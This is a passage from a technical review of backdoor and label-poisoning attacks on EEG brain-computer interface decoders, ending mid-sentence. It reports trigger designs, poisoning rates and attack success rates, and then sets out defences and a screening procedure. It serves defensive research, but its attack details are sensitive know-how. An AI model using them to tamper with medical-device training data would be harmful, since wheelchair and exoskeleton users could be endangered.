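Another useful control, which Jiang and colleagues did not report, is to change the labels without adding any signal. Any loss of accuracy that remains comes from the wrong labels, not the trigger. This control needs only one more training run.

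An ASR measured on one person is imprecise because it is based on few trials. In the two-hand version of dataset 2a, each target user has 72 left-hand trials. If the decoder classifies 75% of them correctly, 54 count towards the ASR, and an ASR of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Averaging over nine people reduces this error but can hide a user for whom the backdoor nearly always works. Jiang and colleagues found clear differences in ASR between target users on one dataset, so a tester should keep the individual results.

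### Backdoors when the labels match

Jiang and colleagues credit the first poisoning experiment on BCIs to a 2020 paper by some of the same researchers. In that experiment, the poison set came from one person's trials, which resembles having a single dishonest contributor. The trigger did not have to start at a particular moment in the trial. This makes the attack more practical, because someone sending interference into an EEG cap is unlikely to know exactly when the next trial begins.

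Jiang and colleagues kept this kind of trigger but drew the altered trials from the pooled data of all the source subjects, as a dishonest publisher could. They used four datasets, each with two classes:

- **P300:** eight people watched six flashing images, and the decoder had to recognise the response to the image they were waiting for. The attacker's class was "target", meaning the awaited image.
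- **ERN:** sixteen people used a typing program, and the decoder had to tell from their reaction whether the program had chosen the right item. ERN stands for error-related negativity, a brain response to noticing a mistake. The attacker's class was "good feedback", so a successful attack would hide typing errors.
- **Dataset 2a:** nine people imagined moving the left or right hand. The attacker's class was "right hand".
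- **Dataset 1:** seven recordings, described as the same two movements, with the same attacker's class.

They trained three convolutional networks: EEGNet, DeepCNN (four convolutional blocks) and ShallowCNN (one block). They applied EA to all the data and used no labelled trials from the target user. They used a fifth of the source trials to decide when to stop training. These trials came from the same poisoned pool, as they would if the builder didn't suspect poisoning, so the stopping rule could not keep the network from learning the backdoor.

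The table gives ASRs in percent at a poisoning rate of 5%. Each cell shows the ASR for the clean decoder, the ASR for the decoder trained with randomly chosen poisoned trials, and the best ASR among six methods of choosing the trials deliberately.

| Dataset | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 0.4 / 83.2 / 94.3 | 0.1 / 79.0 / 92.9 | 0.3 / 31.8 / 50.4 |
| ERN | 1.5 / 78.1 / 94.0 | 2.4 / 75.8 / 92.4 | 7.1 / 38.1 / 77.5 |
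| Dataset 2a | 4.5 / 96.6 / 99.3 | 0.3 / 61.6 / 87.4 | 0.0 / 5.0 / 30.3 |
| Dataset 1 | 0.7 / 73.4 / 85.7 | 0.2 / 56.1 / 86.9 | 12.5 / 33.1 / 92.6 |
| Average | 1.8 / 82.8 / 92.7 | 0.7 / 68.1 / 89.0 | 5.0 / 27.0 / 62.3 |

The last figure in the average row is for the single method with the highest average for that network. Even this figure slightly overstates how well a real attacker would do, because they would have to pick a method in advance.

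On dataset 2a, about 58 altered trials were enough for the trigger to flip almost every left-hand trial that EEGNet had classified correctly. The backdoor worked even though EA applies a different matrix to each person's data, which gave the trigger a somewhat different shape for each source subject and for the target user.

Average balanced accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points under random poisoning, but only because of dataset 1, where it rose by 3.0 to 5.6 points. That rise may be an accident, since wrong labels are unlikely to make a decoder better and dataset 1 has only seven recordings, some of them simulated. On the other three datasets, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 2.9 points, with average losses of 0.6 points for EEGNet, 1.0 for DeepCNN and 1.6 for ShallowCNN. A builder would not notice average losses of that size, so an ordinary accuracy test would still miss these backdoors.

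Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% quickly increased the attack success rate, especially for EEGNet and DeepCNN, and left accuracy roughly stable. Carefully selecting the trials to poison helped most at low rates, while random selection worked nearly as well at higher rates.

Some of the selection methods require the attacker to train a model first. Jiang and colleagues tested whether these methods still worked when the builder used a different network, and report ASRs far above those of clean decoders in every case. This shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the builder's network. It is less clear whether selection still helps when the networks differ, because random poisoning, the relevant comparison, also easily beats a clean decoder.

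A low ASR for one trigger is weak evidence that a network is safe, so a tester should try several. ShallowCNN looks like the safest choice in the table, particularly on dataset 2a, where it was only 1.7 points less accurate than EEGNet when both were clean. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it has too little capacity to memorise the trigger. But they also tried three other weak signals as triggers, and one of them raised ShallowCNN's ASR on dataset 2a under random poisoning from 5.0% to 84.6% at the same poisoning rate.

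These results are for decoders that received no further training. Retraining on the target user's own trials weakened the backdoors, but not reliably. Adding artificially varied training data generally had little effect.

### The one test with different labels

Jiang and colleagues then ran the only known experiment on poisoning with mismatched label sets. They used three of the four classes in dataset 2a, with left-hand and right-hand imagery from the source subjects and tongue and right-hand imagery from the target user. Label alignment (LA) matched the right-hand classes with each other and paired left hand with tongue. The attacker's class was again "right hand", so the poisoned trials were left-hand trials with the trigger added and the label changed. A successful attack would make the decoder classify the target user's tongue imagery as "right hand" when the trigger was present.

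The poisoning rate was 20%, four times the rate in the main experiments. If that rate applies to all 1,152 source trials, the attacker altered about 230 of them, or 40% of the left-hand trials. The source data would then contain about 806 trials labelled "right hand" and 346 labelled "left hand". Anyone who knew that the original recordings were balanced could spot the imbalance by counting labels.

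The table sets the results beside those for the two-hand task on the same dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Network | ASR, same labels (EA, 5% random poison) | ASR, different labels (LA, 20% random poison) | ASR, different labels, selected trials | Balanced accuracy, different labels, random poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 96.6 | 24.7 | 20.3–29.1 | 70.9 |
| DeepCNN | 61.6 | 20.3 | 19.1–25.7 | 70.3 |
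| ShallowCNN | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.2–11.3 | 74.2 |

The backdoor was far weaker in EEGNet and DeepCNN, despite four times as much poison. The ShallowCNN result isn't evidence of weakening, because this trigger had barely worked on that model before. Jiang and colleagues write that their selection methods slightly outperformed random choice in most cases, and they did in 13 of the 18 comparisons. But most of the differences are only a few points, and for EEGNet two of the six methods did worse than random choice, so on this evidence selection was no longer useful.

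The fall from 96.6% to 24.7% cannot be attributed to LA alone, because the alignment method, the target user's task, the poisoning rate and the number of labelled target trials all changed between the two tests. Running EA on the same pair of label sets at the same poisoning rate would have isolated the effect of LA, but Jiang and colleagues do not report such a run.

They also give no results for clean decoders in this test. Elsewhere in the paper, clean decoders had ASRs between 0% and 13.5%. If EEGNet's clean ASR here was near the top of that range, poisoning accounts for only about 11 of its 24.7 points. ShallowCNN's 6.5% is within the range, so that decoder may have no backdoor. The accuracies of 70% to 74% are well above chance, but without clean decoders for comparison, they don't show whether poisoning reduced accuracy for the target user.

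The choice of labels also favoured the attacker. Jiang and colleagues reason that the target user must have the attacker's class, so they gave the two sides a class in common. This removes the uncertainty about the pairing that an attacker would face with the wheelchair user, who shares no class with the hand recordings. The experiment covers one pair of label sets from one dataset, in which everyone wore the same kind of cap.

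An ASR of 24.7% means the trigger turned roughly 12 of each person's 50 or so eligible tongue trials into "right hand". Errors at that rate would be dangerous in a wheelchair, and an attacker could leave the trigger on for longer. LA may make this attack harder, but the result doesn't justify relying on it as a defence.

No one seems to have replicated the mismatched-label test, though other groups have built their own EEG backdoors. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*, describe one meant to steer a decoder towards any output the attacker chooses, whereas most earlier attacks used a single target class. *Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 97.12% on BCI competition data, with a clean accuracy of 85.16%. These papers make it more believable that EEG decoders in general can learn hidden triggers, since the evidence no longer comes from a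 single research group.

### Why the backdoor may have weakened

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the ASRs may be low because LA transforms each class with a different matrix, which could greatly distort the trigger that the network sees in training.

LA's use of a different matrix for each class doesn't fully explain the distortion. By the time the builder runs LA, all the poisoned trials carry the label "right hand", so LA applies the right-hand matrix to every one of them. Within each source subject, the trigger therefore has one shape after alignment. The shape differs between source subjects, but this is also true under EA, where the backdoor worked well.

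A mismatch between training and use may matter more, but no one has measured it, so what follows is inference. Suppose the right-hand matrix for one source subject is A = diag(2, 0.5), and the trigger is equal on two electrodes, (1, 1). The trigger becomes (2, 0.5) in the training data but stays (1, 1) in the target user's untransformed trials. A simple detector tuned to the training version would weight the electrodes by 2 and 0.5. Its response would be 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.25 to the trigger it was trained on, but 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 to the trigger in use, which is 59% as large.

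There is a difficulty with this account too, because EA causes a similar mismatch. Let R̄_S and R̄_T be the average covariance matrices of the source subject and the target user, and let **1** stand for the trigger's equal weights. After EA, the trigger is R̄_S^(−1/2)**1** in training and R̄_T^(−1/2)**1** in use. Multiplying both by R̄_T^(1/2) gives

R̄_T^(1/2) R̄_S^(−1/2)**1** in training and **1** in use.

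This is the same pair as under LA, except that EA uses overall averages instead of class means. For instance, if the source average is diag(1, 4) and the target average is diag(4, 1), EA turns the trigger into (1, 0.5) in training and (0.5, 1) in use. The first electrode's share is twice as high in training as in use and the second's is half as high, as in the LA example.

The mismatch could explain the result only if it were larger under LA than under EA, which is plausible. Jiang and colleagues chose which of each target user's trials to label by grouping them into ten clusters. This suggests about ten labelled trials per user, or around five per class. A class mean from five trials is much noisier than an average over all of a person's trials. The source subjects' right-hand means were also contaminated, because about 29% of the trials labelled "right hand" were really left-hand trials.

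The per-class matrices could also have weakened the backdoor by making the trigger unnecessary during training. Under EA, a relabelled left-hand trial still looks like the same person's other left-hand trials. The trigger is the only consistent sign that its label should be "right hand", so training strongly pushes the network to learn it. Under LA, the relabelled trials and the other left-hand trials go through different matrices and may no longer look alike, so the network could learn to tell them apart without the trigger.

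Suppose a source subject's means are diag(1, 4) for left hand and diag(4, 1) for right hand, and the target user's are diag(4, 4) for tongue and diag(4, 1) for right hand. LA multiplies the correctly labelled left-hand trials by diag(2, 1), which moves them to diag(4, 4). The right-hand means already agree, so the right-hand matrix is the identity if we ignore the effect of the relabelled trials on the source mean. The relabelled trials therefore stay at diag(1, 4). Power at the first electrode is then 4 in the correctly labelled left-hand trials and 1 in the relabelled ones, so the network can separate them and fit the false labels without using the trigger.

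A builder with access to a public dataset could tell these explanations apart fairly easily:

- **Run EA on the same pair of label sets at the same poisoning rate.** If the ASR is high, LA is responsible for the fall. If it is low, the change of task probably matters more.
- **Add the aligned version of the trigger to the test trials, in place of the original.** If the ASR recovers, the mismatch between training and use was the main cause. The source subjects have different matrices, so the tester would have to try each version.
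- **Relabel the same trials without adding a trigger.** If the network can still pick out the relabelled trials among those it was not trained on, it didn't need the trigger to do so.

If LA weakened the backdoor because the class means were noisy, a longer calibration session, which makes LA more accurate, might also make the backdoor stronger. If instead the per-class matrices made the trigger unnecessary, better class means would not necessarily have that effect. Neither explanation covers an attacker who knows that the builder will use LA and plans for it.

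### Classical decoders, and harm without a backdoor

Jiang and colleagues also poisoned two decoders that do not use neural networks. They combined common spatial patterns (CSP) with a support vector machine (SVM) for the imagery datasets, and xDAWN with an SVM for the P300 and ERN datasets. Source and target had the same classes, and the poisoning rate was 5%. The table gives percentages, and its columns for selected trials show the worst outcome for the builder among the six selection methods.

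| Dataset and decoder | Balanced accuracy: clean / random | Lowest, selected trials | ASR: clean / random | Highest, selected trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, xDAWN with SVM | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.3 | 13.5 / 91.8 | 95.1 |
| ERN, xDAWN with SVM | 65.1 / 64.7 | 61.9 | 9.1 / 32.4 | 41.4 |
| Dataset 2a, CSP with SVM | 71.6 / 71.5 | 65.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Dataset 1, CSP with SVM | 79.5 / 79.0 | 65.6 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 |

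The xDAWN decoder learned the backdoor on the P300 data about as well as the neural networks did, so being simple does not by itself protect a decoder. The trigger almost never worked with CSP. Jiang and colleagues call this strong resistance but do not explain it.

One likely reason is that the trigger was the same on every electrode. CSP finds weighted combinations of electrodes, and the useful ones often subtract one area of the scalp from another, which removes any signal that is equal on both. Subtracting the average of all electrodes from each one, a common preprocessing step, should also remove this trigger completely, whatever the decoder. Electrodes and wires differ in how much interference they pick up, so real interference is unlikely to be this uniform, and a tester should not rely on a perfectly equal trigger.

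CSP may not resist every backdoor. Jiang and colleagues added a signal to the EEG, but *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) describes an attack that filters the EEG instead, which was effective on three datasets from different kinds of BCI task. CSP depends on the relations between electrodes, and a filter that remixes the channels would change them. Subtracting one electrode from another would not necessarily cancel this change. A tester who plans to use CSP should therefore try a filter as a trigger as well as an added signal.

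The accuracy columns also show that poisoning can make a decoder less accurate even when the trigger rarely or never works. On dataset 1, random poisoning lowered the CSP decoder's accuracy by only half a point. When Jiang and colleagues selected the poisoned trials, accuracy fell from 79.5% to between 65.6% and 72.6%, depending on the method, while the ASR stayed at 0.0%. On dataset 2a, five of the six selection methods lowered the CSP decoder's accuracy, by 3 to 6 points. On the same data, one method lowered ShallowCNN's accuracy from 74.0% to 67.9%, although the trigger worked on only 14.5% of eligible trials.

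The random and selected conditions had the same number of wrong labels, so the choice of trials must have caused most of the extra damage. CSP computes its filters from the average covariance matrix of each class, and a few influential trials with the wrong label can distort both averages. Relabelling the selected trials without adding the trigger would show whether the wrong labels alone caused the damage.

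When accuracy falls from 79.5% to 65.6% with no trigger present, someone controlling a device goes from about one wrong command in five to about one in three. A builder who measured only the ASR would have recorded a perfect result. Without a decoder trained on clean source data for comparison, 65.6% would look like an ordinary score for a new user.

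## Screening sources and limiting what one of them can do

A builder rarely has a known-clean copy of a downloaded dataset, so they can compare a poisoned decoder with a clean one only in a rehearsal. For a real transfer, they have to combine several weaker checks, some of which work only before alignment because alignment removes the differences they rely on.

### Checking the files and the labels

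Bagley and colleagues point out that public EEG datasets come with no guarantee of integrity. They recommend that developers track where source data came from, verify the files cryptographically, control access to them and keep auditing them before training.

The usual way to verify a file is with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one voltage reading changes. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the laboratory published, the file is almost certainly the one the laboratory hashed. This detects tampering on a mirror site or in a shared folder, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, who can publish the hash of a poisoned file. The builder should get the hash by a different route from the file, since anyone who can replace one on a website can probably replace both.

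The builder should ask for the raw recordings and run their own band-pass filter on them. This might have removed the triggers in Jiang and colleagues' motor-imagery experiments. Their decoders used frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz, but one of their alternative triggers was a 1 Hz sine wave. On dataset 2a it gave EEGNet an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.3%, so they almost certainly added it after filtering, and filtering again would have removed it. By calculation, it would also remove more than 90% of the power of their main trigger, the pulse. Filtering is an easy precaution, but it won't stop every attack, because an attacker could choose a trigger between 8 and 30 Hz, and P300 decoders keep much lower frequencies.

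Averaging many trials might also reveal a trigger, as Jiang and colleagues warn attackers. But in their experiments they started the pulse at a random moment in each trial, so a simple average would blur it.

Counting labels is just as easy. In the two-hand version of dataset 2a, poisoning 5% of the trials, spread evenly over eight people, would leave each person with about 65 left-hand and 79 right-hand trials instead of 72 of each. The attacker could hide this by dropping some right-hand trials and blaming artefacts. Label checks would also miss the EEG backdoor that Bagley and colleagues describe, which changes only the frequency content of correctly labelled trials.

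A builder can look for individual false labels by training a decoder on part of one source subject's data and classifying the rest. Suppose the decoder is right 75% of the time and seven of the 79 trials labeled "right hand" are really left-hand ones. It will classify about 23 of the 79 as "left hand", but only about five of those will have false labels. The check should work better against an attacker who picks the trials that a trained network classifies most confidently, as some of Jiang and colleagues' selection methods do, because false labels on these trials are the most obvious. Common spatial patterns (CSP) is a good decoder for this check because Jiang and colleagues' pulse had almost no effect on it. EEGNet might learn the pulse from the other altered trials and reproduce the false labels.

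Evidence that the publisher didn't supply, such as the log of the computer that displayed the cues, is better still. The eye-movement channels in dataset 2a might also help if people glanced towards the arrow, but someone who can alter the EEG channels can probably alter these too.

### Why distances have to come before alignment

The earlier example of a contaminated mean shows how alignment can hide tampering. Two source subjects have identical recordings, with left-hand trials at diag(1, 4) and right-hand trials at diag(4, 1). Someone then changes 10% of one subject's left-hand trials to diag(100, 4). The table gives Riemannian distances, using arithmetic means.

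| Comparison | Before alignment | After Euclidean alignment (EA) | After label alignment (LA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two people's overall averages | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Between their left-hand means | 2.39 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Between the left-hand and right-hand means, tampered / untampered subject | 1.71 / 1.96 | 1.71 / 1.96 | 1.96 / 1.96 |
| Between an altered and an unaltered left-hand trial | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

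EA makes everyone's average the identity matrix, so comparing overall averages afterwards shows no differences. LA also makes every class mean equal to the target user's, which removes any difference in how well the classes separate. Outlying single trials remain visible after both methods, but by then the contaminated mean has already misplaced the good trials, so the builder would have to align the data again.

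The distance between a person's own class means is good for comparing people, because any invertible mixing of the channels leaves it unchanged. A low value can be a sign of mislabelled or noisy data. But in this example, relabelling seven of the 72 left-hand trials lowers the distance only from 1.96 to 1.75, and the distance varies far more than that among honest people. Swapping all the labels doesn't change it. To detect a swap, the builder can check whether right-hand imagery weakens the rhythms over the left side of the head, as it usually does.

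These distances can't detect a faint trigger. On dataset 2a, Jiang and colleagues' pulse had an amplitude of 15% of the signal's standard deviation and was on for a fifth of the time, so it added less than half a percent to an electrode's average power.

### Averages that resist outliers

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the trials, whereas the Riemannian mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so distant trials influence the median much less. Suppose 90 trials are at one point and 10 are at another, a distance d away. Moving the estimate a fraction t of the way towards the 10 adds 90td to the sum of distances and removes only 10td, so the sum is smallest at t = 0 and the median stays at the location of the 90 trials.

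In the example, the geometric median of the tampered left-hand class is therefore exactly diag(1, 4). LA then moves the unaltered trials to diag(4, 1), the feet mean, as it would have without tampering.

A trimmed mean discards the trials farthest from a reference point and averages the rest. The builder has to choose that point and how many trials to discard.

| Average of the tampered class | First power (true value 1) | First power of unaltered trials after LA (should be 4) |
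|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.9 | 0.37 |
| Arithmetic mean without the 5% farthest from the median | 6.2 | 0.64 |
| Arithmetic mean without the 10% farthest from the median | 1 | 4 |
| Log-Euclidean mean | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| Geometric median | 1 | 4 |

Trimming 5% is too little because half of the altered trials remain. Trimming around the contaminated arithmetic mean is worse, because that mean is closer to the altered trials (a distance of 2.22) than to the unaltered ones (2.39). This discards good trials and raises the estimate from 10.9 to 12.

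An estimate's breakdown point is the share of the data that someone must alter to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the arithmetic, log-Euclidean and Riemannian means, one sufficiently extreme trial is enough. For a trimmed mean, the breakdown point is roughly the share discarded, provided the builder measures distances from a robust centre. For the geometric median, it is 50%.

Staying below the breakdown point limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the log power of the unaltered trials follows a bell curve, altering 10% of the trials in one direction shifts the median by 0.14 standard deviations, and altering 40% shifts it by 0.97. These figures, like those in the table, are calculated rather than measured on EEG.

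When someone alters most of a class, the median moves to the altered trials. If 60% of the left-hand trials were at diag(100, 4), LA would move those to the feet mean and the unaltered 40% to diag(0.04, 1). A builder who then removed outliers would delete the unaltered trials.

An attack that alters a small share of the whole dataset can alter most of one person's trials in a class. For example, 58 trials are 5% of the 1,152 source trials but 81% of one subject's left-hand class. Attackers may concentrate their changes this way unintentionally. When Jiang and colleagues counted the poisoned trials from each source subject in the P300 data, they found that several of their selection methods had taken very different numbers from different people.

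The median also leaves the altered trials in the training set, at diag(400, 1) in the example, so the builder still has to remove them or reduce their weight. It does not defend against backdoors either, and more accurate class means might make them stronger.

### Limiting each contributor's weight

Some training methods give more influence to whoever supplies more data. *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) trains an EEG decoder by federated learning, and the server weights each contributor's model in proportion to their number of trials. If seven people supply 144 trials each and an eighth supplies 1,440, the eighth has 59% of the weight, compared with 12.5% if all eight were weighted equally.

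Even if everyone contributes the same amount of data, one person can supply enough poison for a backdoor. One of eight contributors could reach a poisoning rate of 6.25% by relabelling all their left-hand trials. That is above the 5% that worked well against EEGNet, though poison from a single person might generalise less well. To limit each contributor's poisoning rate to 1% or less, the builder would need at least 50 contributors of equal size.

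In federated learning, a dishonest contributor can also exaggerate the changes to their copy of the model, so the server has to limit the size of each update as well as its weight. Bagley and colleagues warn that robust ways of combining updates address only part of the threat. The builder also never sees the recordings, and so can't run most of the checks described so far.

### Leaving out one source at a time

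Once the decoder is trained, the builder can retrain it with one source subject left out at a time and compare the predictions for the target user. This first comparison needs no labels. Suppose there are 40 test trials, and removing any one of the first seven subjects changes two to four predictions, but removing the eighth changes 11. The eighth subject has an unusual influence, which could help or harm the decoder.

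Checking the predictions against the labels shows which it is. Suppose the full decoder gets 24 of the 40 trials right, and that nine of the 11 changed predictions correct an error and two introduce one. Accuracy then rises from 60% to 77.5%, or 31 of 40. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time, so with eight subjects to test, one such result could easily be luck. The builder should repeat the comparison on trials from another day before rejecting anyone. Neural networks also give somewhat different predictions each time they are trained, so it helps to retrain the full decoder a few times, with nobody left out, and count how many predictions change.

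This check can miss a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't have to affect predictions on clean trials. If the eighth subject had planted one, removing them might change three of the 40 clean predictions, just as removing any other subject might. The backdoor's effect would appear only on trials that contained the trigger.

The builder can therefore add a set of plausible signals to the test trials, such as pulses and sine waves of several frequencies, and compare the decoders again. If adding a 10 Hz sine wave changes the full decoder's output to "right hand" on 20 trials, but changes only two for the decoder trained without the eighth subject, the builder has good reason to investigate that subject. Finding no such difference is only weak evidence that the data is clean, because the real trigger may not be in the set.

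Leaving out one person also doesn't help if a dishonest publisher has poisoned everyone's recordings, because each smaller dataset has about the same poisoning rate as the full one. If the data comes from several publishers, the builder should leave out one publisher at a time as well.

### Fine-tuning on the target user's trials

Jiang and colleagues tested whether clean data from the target user could remove a backdoor. They poisoned 5% of the source trials, trained each network, and then fine-tuned all its layers on 20% of the target user's trials, with labels. The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets, before and after this fine-tuning. The middle column is for the selection method with the highest average ASR in each case.

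| Network | ASR, random poison | ASR, selected poison | Balanced accuracy, random poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 82.8 → 47.7 | 92.7 → 68.7 | 67.1 → 70.3 |
| DeepCNN | 68.1 → 18.1 | 89.0 → 43.7 | 67.7 → 68.8 |
| ShallowCNN | 27.0 → 4.7 | 62.3 → 37.6 | 66.5 → 67.8 |

Fine-tuning is worth doing because it weakened most of the backdoors and slightly improved accuracy, but it does not reliably remove them. After fine-tuning, EEGNet's attack success rate (ASR) on dataset 2a was still 72.7% under random poisoning and 90.6% with the most effective selection methods. ShallowCNN's ASR on dataset 1 rose with two selection methods, from 58.4% to 64.2% with one and from 63.3% to 69.8% with the other.

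EEGNet's largest drop was on the P300 data, from 83.2% to 11.0%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hides a trigger more easily when the trigger is faint, as it was on the P300 data and dataset 2a. This doesn't fit the dataset 2a results well, because DeepCNN's ASR fell by about 48 points both there and on dataset 1, where the trigger was twice as strong relative to the signal. The number of labelled trials may matter more. A fifth of the target user's data was about 660 trials on the P300 dataset and only 29 on dataset 2a.

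They don't report results for fine-tuned clean decoders, so it is unclear how much of the remaining attack success rate comes from poisoning. All of these tests also used identical label sets. Fine-tuning might help more when the label sets differ, because the target user's trials are then the only real examples of some classes, but no one appears to have tested this.

The 29 trials take about four minutes to record at eight seconds each, so most users could supply them. The builder should retrain every layer, because a backdoor can survive if some layers stay frozen.

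### Augmenting the training data

Augmentation means adding artificially varied copies of the training trials. Jiang and colleagues tried adding noise, rescaling the signal, shifting its frequencies and weakening some channels, and concluded that augmentation generally gave no significant protection. Under random poisoning on dataset 2a, the attack success rate against EEGNet was between 91.0% and 97.0% with augmentation, compared with 96.6% without it.

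Shifting the frequencies lowered DeepCNN's attack success rate (ASR) from 61.6% to 34.4% on dataset 2a and from 79.0% to 48.6% on the P300 data. For ShallowCNN on dataset 1, however, all four kinds of augmentation raised the ASR, from 33.1% to between 61.8% and 70.3%. Augmentation may have protected poorly partly because the altered copies were added to the poisoned trials instead of replacing them, so the networks were still trained on the original trigger.

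### Three defences built for new data

*SSDA* (Ahmed, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence for users who receive a trained model but not the data behind it. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced another defence, DiffAdapt. Together with SAFE, these defences cover three different threats.

| Defence | What the attacker alters | Tested on poisoned source data? | Type of data |
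|---|---|---|---|
| SSDA | The source model, through its training data | Yes | Images |
| DiffAdapt | The target user's unlabelled data | No, on poisoned target data | Images |
| SAFE | The input while the decoder is in use | No, on perturbed test inputs | EEG |

**SSDA** uses the spectral norm of each channel's weights to measure how strongly the channel can amplify its input. It sets a channel's weights to zero if their norm is more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer. For example, if a layer's five channels have norms of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, the average is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so SSDA zeroes only the last channel. This compression reduces accuracy, so SSDA adapts a second, uncompressed copy of the model to the target data, then retrains the compressed model using that copy's predictions as labels and penalises large norms.

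In one transfer from photographs to artworks, SSDA lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.59% to 3.05%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 74.17%. An earlier defence that only removes channels left an ASR of 15.00% and cut accuracy to 56.53%. SSDA did worse against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, leaving ASRs of 56.02% and 55.42% in two of six transfers on a smaller dataset. Training with SSDA takes up to twice as long.

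SSDA is the only one of the three that addresses poisoned sources, so it is the most relevant to someone using a supplier's EEG model. But SSDA keeps the source model's output classes, and a wheelchair user with new classes would need a new output layer. EEGNet is also much smaller than the image networks in these tests, so removing channels might reduce its accuracy more.

**DiffAdapt** defends against poisoning of the unlabelled data a model is adapted to, which would correspond to tampering with the target user's calibration recording. It first adapts the model to this data, then adds random noise to each image and measures how much the prediction changes. Predictions for poisoned images tend to change less, because both the trigger and the real content point to the attacker's class. It averages the change over all images with the same predicted class, uses that average as their weight,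 and adapts the model again.

On one dataset, DiffAdapt lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 81.6% to 15.4% with one adaptation method and from 57.6% to 6.0% with another, while accuracy fell by about two points. On a larger dataset with a different trigger, the ASR fell only from 80.8% to 69.6%. DiffAdapt doubles the computation and assumes that the source and target have the same classes.

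Weighting whole classes seems particularly unsuitable for a two-command BCI. If the average change were 0.05 for "feet" and 0.20 for "tongue", each foot trial would count a quarter as much as each tongue trial, even though foot imagery might just be easier to recognise and therefore less sensitive to noise. Sheng and colleagues tested datasets with 31 to 65 classes, where reducing the weight of one class matters much less.

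**SAFE** trains the decoder on trials with small changes chosen to cause errors, and perturbs the network's weights during training. It also normalises the signals separately for each small batch of trials. Jia and colleagues tested it on five EEG datasets with no labelled data from the new user. On a dataset with six imagined movements (16.7% by guessing), it raised accuracy on clean trials from 35.53% to 41.86% over the same federated training without these additions. Against attackers who knew the model, accuracy rose from 10.28% to 27.75%. The gain on clean trials came from the batch normalisation, which reached 42.27% by itself.

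SAFE's tests used batches of eight trials. In live use, the device would have to wait for several trials or keep recent ones to compute the same statistics.

Jia and colleagues also mention alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT), an earlier method that aligns the EEG and then trains on perturbed trials. They say it improves accuracy on both clean and perturbed trials.

Either method seems unlikely to stop a backdoor. Both train a decoder to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, but they treat the training labels as correct. With poisoned data, they would also train the decoder to give the attacker's answer more consistently when the trigger is present. Wu worked on both SAFE and Jiang and colleagues' backdoor experiments, so testing SAFE against those backdoors would be a natural next step.

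### The cost of rejecting honest people

Recordings from honest contributors vary widely. On a dataset of 14 people imagining left-hand and right-hand movements, SAFE's accuracy ranged from 47.5% for one person to 94.75% for another. A rule that rejected people whose classes were hard to separate would exclude many honest contributors.

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose 1% of source subjects have had their data tampered with, and a check flags 90% of those subjects and 5% of honest ones. About 85% of the flagged subjects will then be honest. With eight honest subjects, the check has a 34% chance of flagging at least one, and rejecting that person would discard an eighth of the source data.

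Screening out unusual sources may also hurt the users who most need the device. Someone with a brain injury may produce signals unlike those of healthy volunteers, and their most useful source subject could be another patient whom the screening rule marks as an outlier. Giving a flagged person's data less weight or asking their laboratory for the original files is therefore usually better than rejecting the data immediately. Rejection is easier to justify after an unexplained hash mismatch, because natural differences between people can't cause one.

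### A screening procedure and when to stop

The builder should write down the thresholds before seeing any results on the target user. Otherwise it is easy to keep removing people until the accuracy looks good.

1. Verify each file's hash and record who collected, labelled and processed the data. If a mismatch has no explanation, don't use the file.
2. Start from the raw recordings and filter them. Compare the label counts with the published experimental design, and check a sample of labels against an independent record.
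3. Before alignment, compute the distance between each person's class means and look for outlying trials. If most of the trials in a class look abnormal, set that person aside, because a median can no longer be trusted.
4. Align the data with the ordinary average and with the geometric median. If the two give clearly different class means, find the trials responsible and repeat the alignment without them.
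5. Limit each contributor's weight, then train the decoder with everyone and again without each person and each publisher.
6. Fine-tune every layer on clean trials from the target user, and keep other trials for testing.
7. Add several possible triggers to the test trials, before filtering, and compare the results with those of a decoder trained only on the target user's data.

Source removal should stop after one complete round. If removing a person seems to help, the improvement should be confirmed on new trials, since the best of eight smaller datasets will often look better by luck. The transfer should be abandoned if the final decoder is no more accurate than one trained on the target user alone, or if a test signal produces the same command far more often with the final decoder than with the target-only one. For a wheelchair or an exoskeleton, data from an untraceable source should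 be left out, even if they improve accuracy.

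## Checking whether the decoder's confidence can be relied on

A decoder that passes these checks will still misclassify many trials, so a wheelchair or an exoskeleton should act only when the decoder's probability for a command exceeds a threshold, such as 80%. The threshold protects the user only if classifications with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) don't measure this, because they depend only on which class has the highest probability. If poisoning raised the highest probability in every trial from 60% to 95%, neither number would change, but the device would start acting on commands it used to ignore.

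### Measuring confidence calibration

Suppose the wheelchair user completes 40 test trials, and on each one the decoder's confidence (the probability it assigns to the class it chooses) is 60%, 80% or 95%.

| Stated confidence | Trials | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 55% |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 67% |
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 81% |

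The expected calibration error (ECE) groups trials into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of trials:

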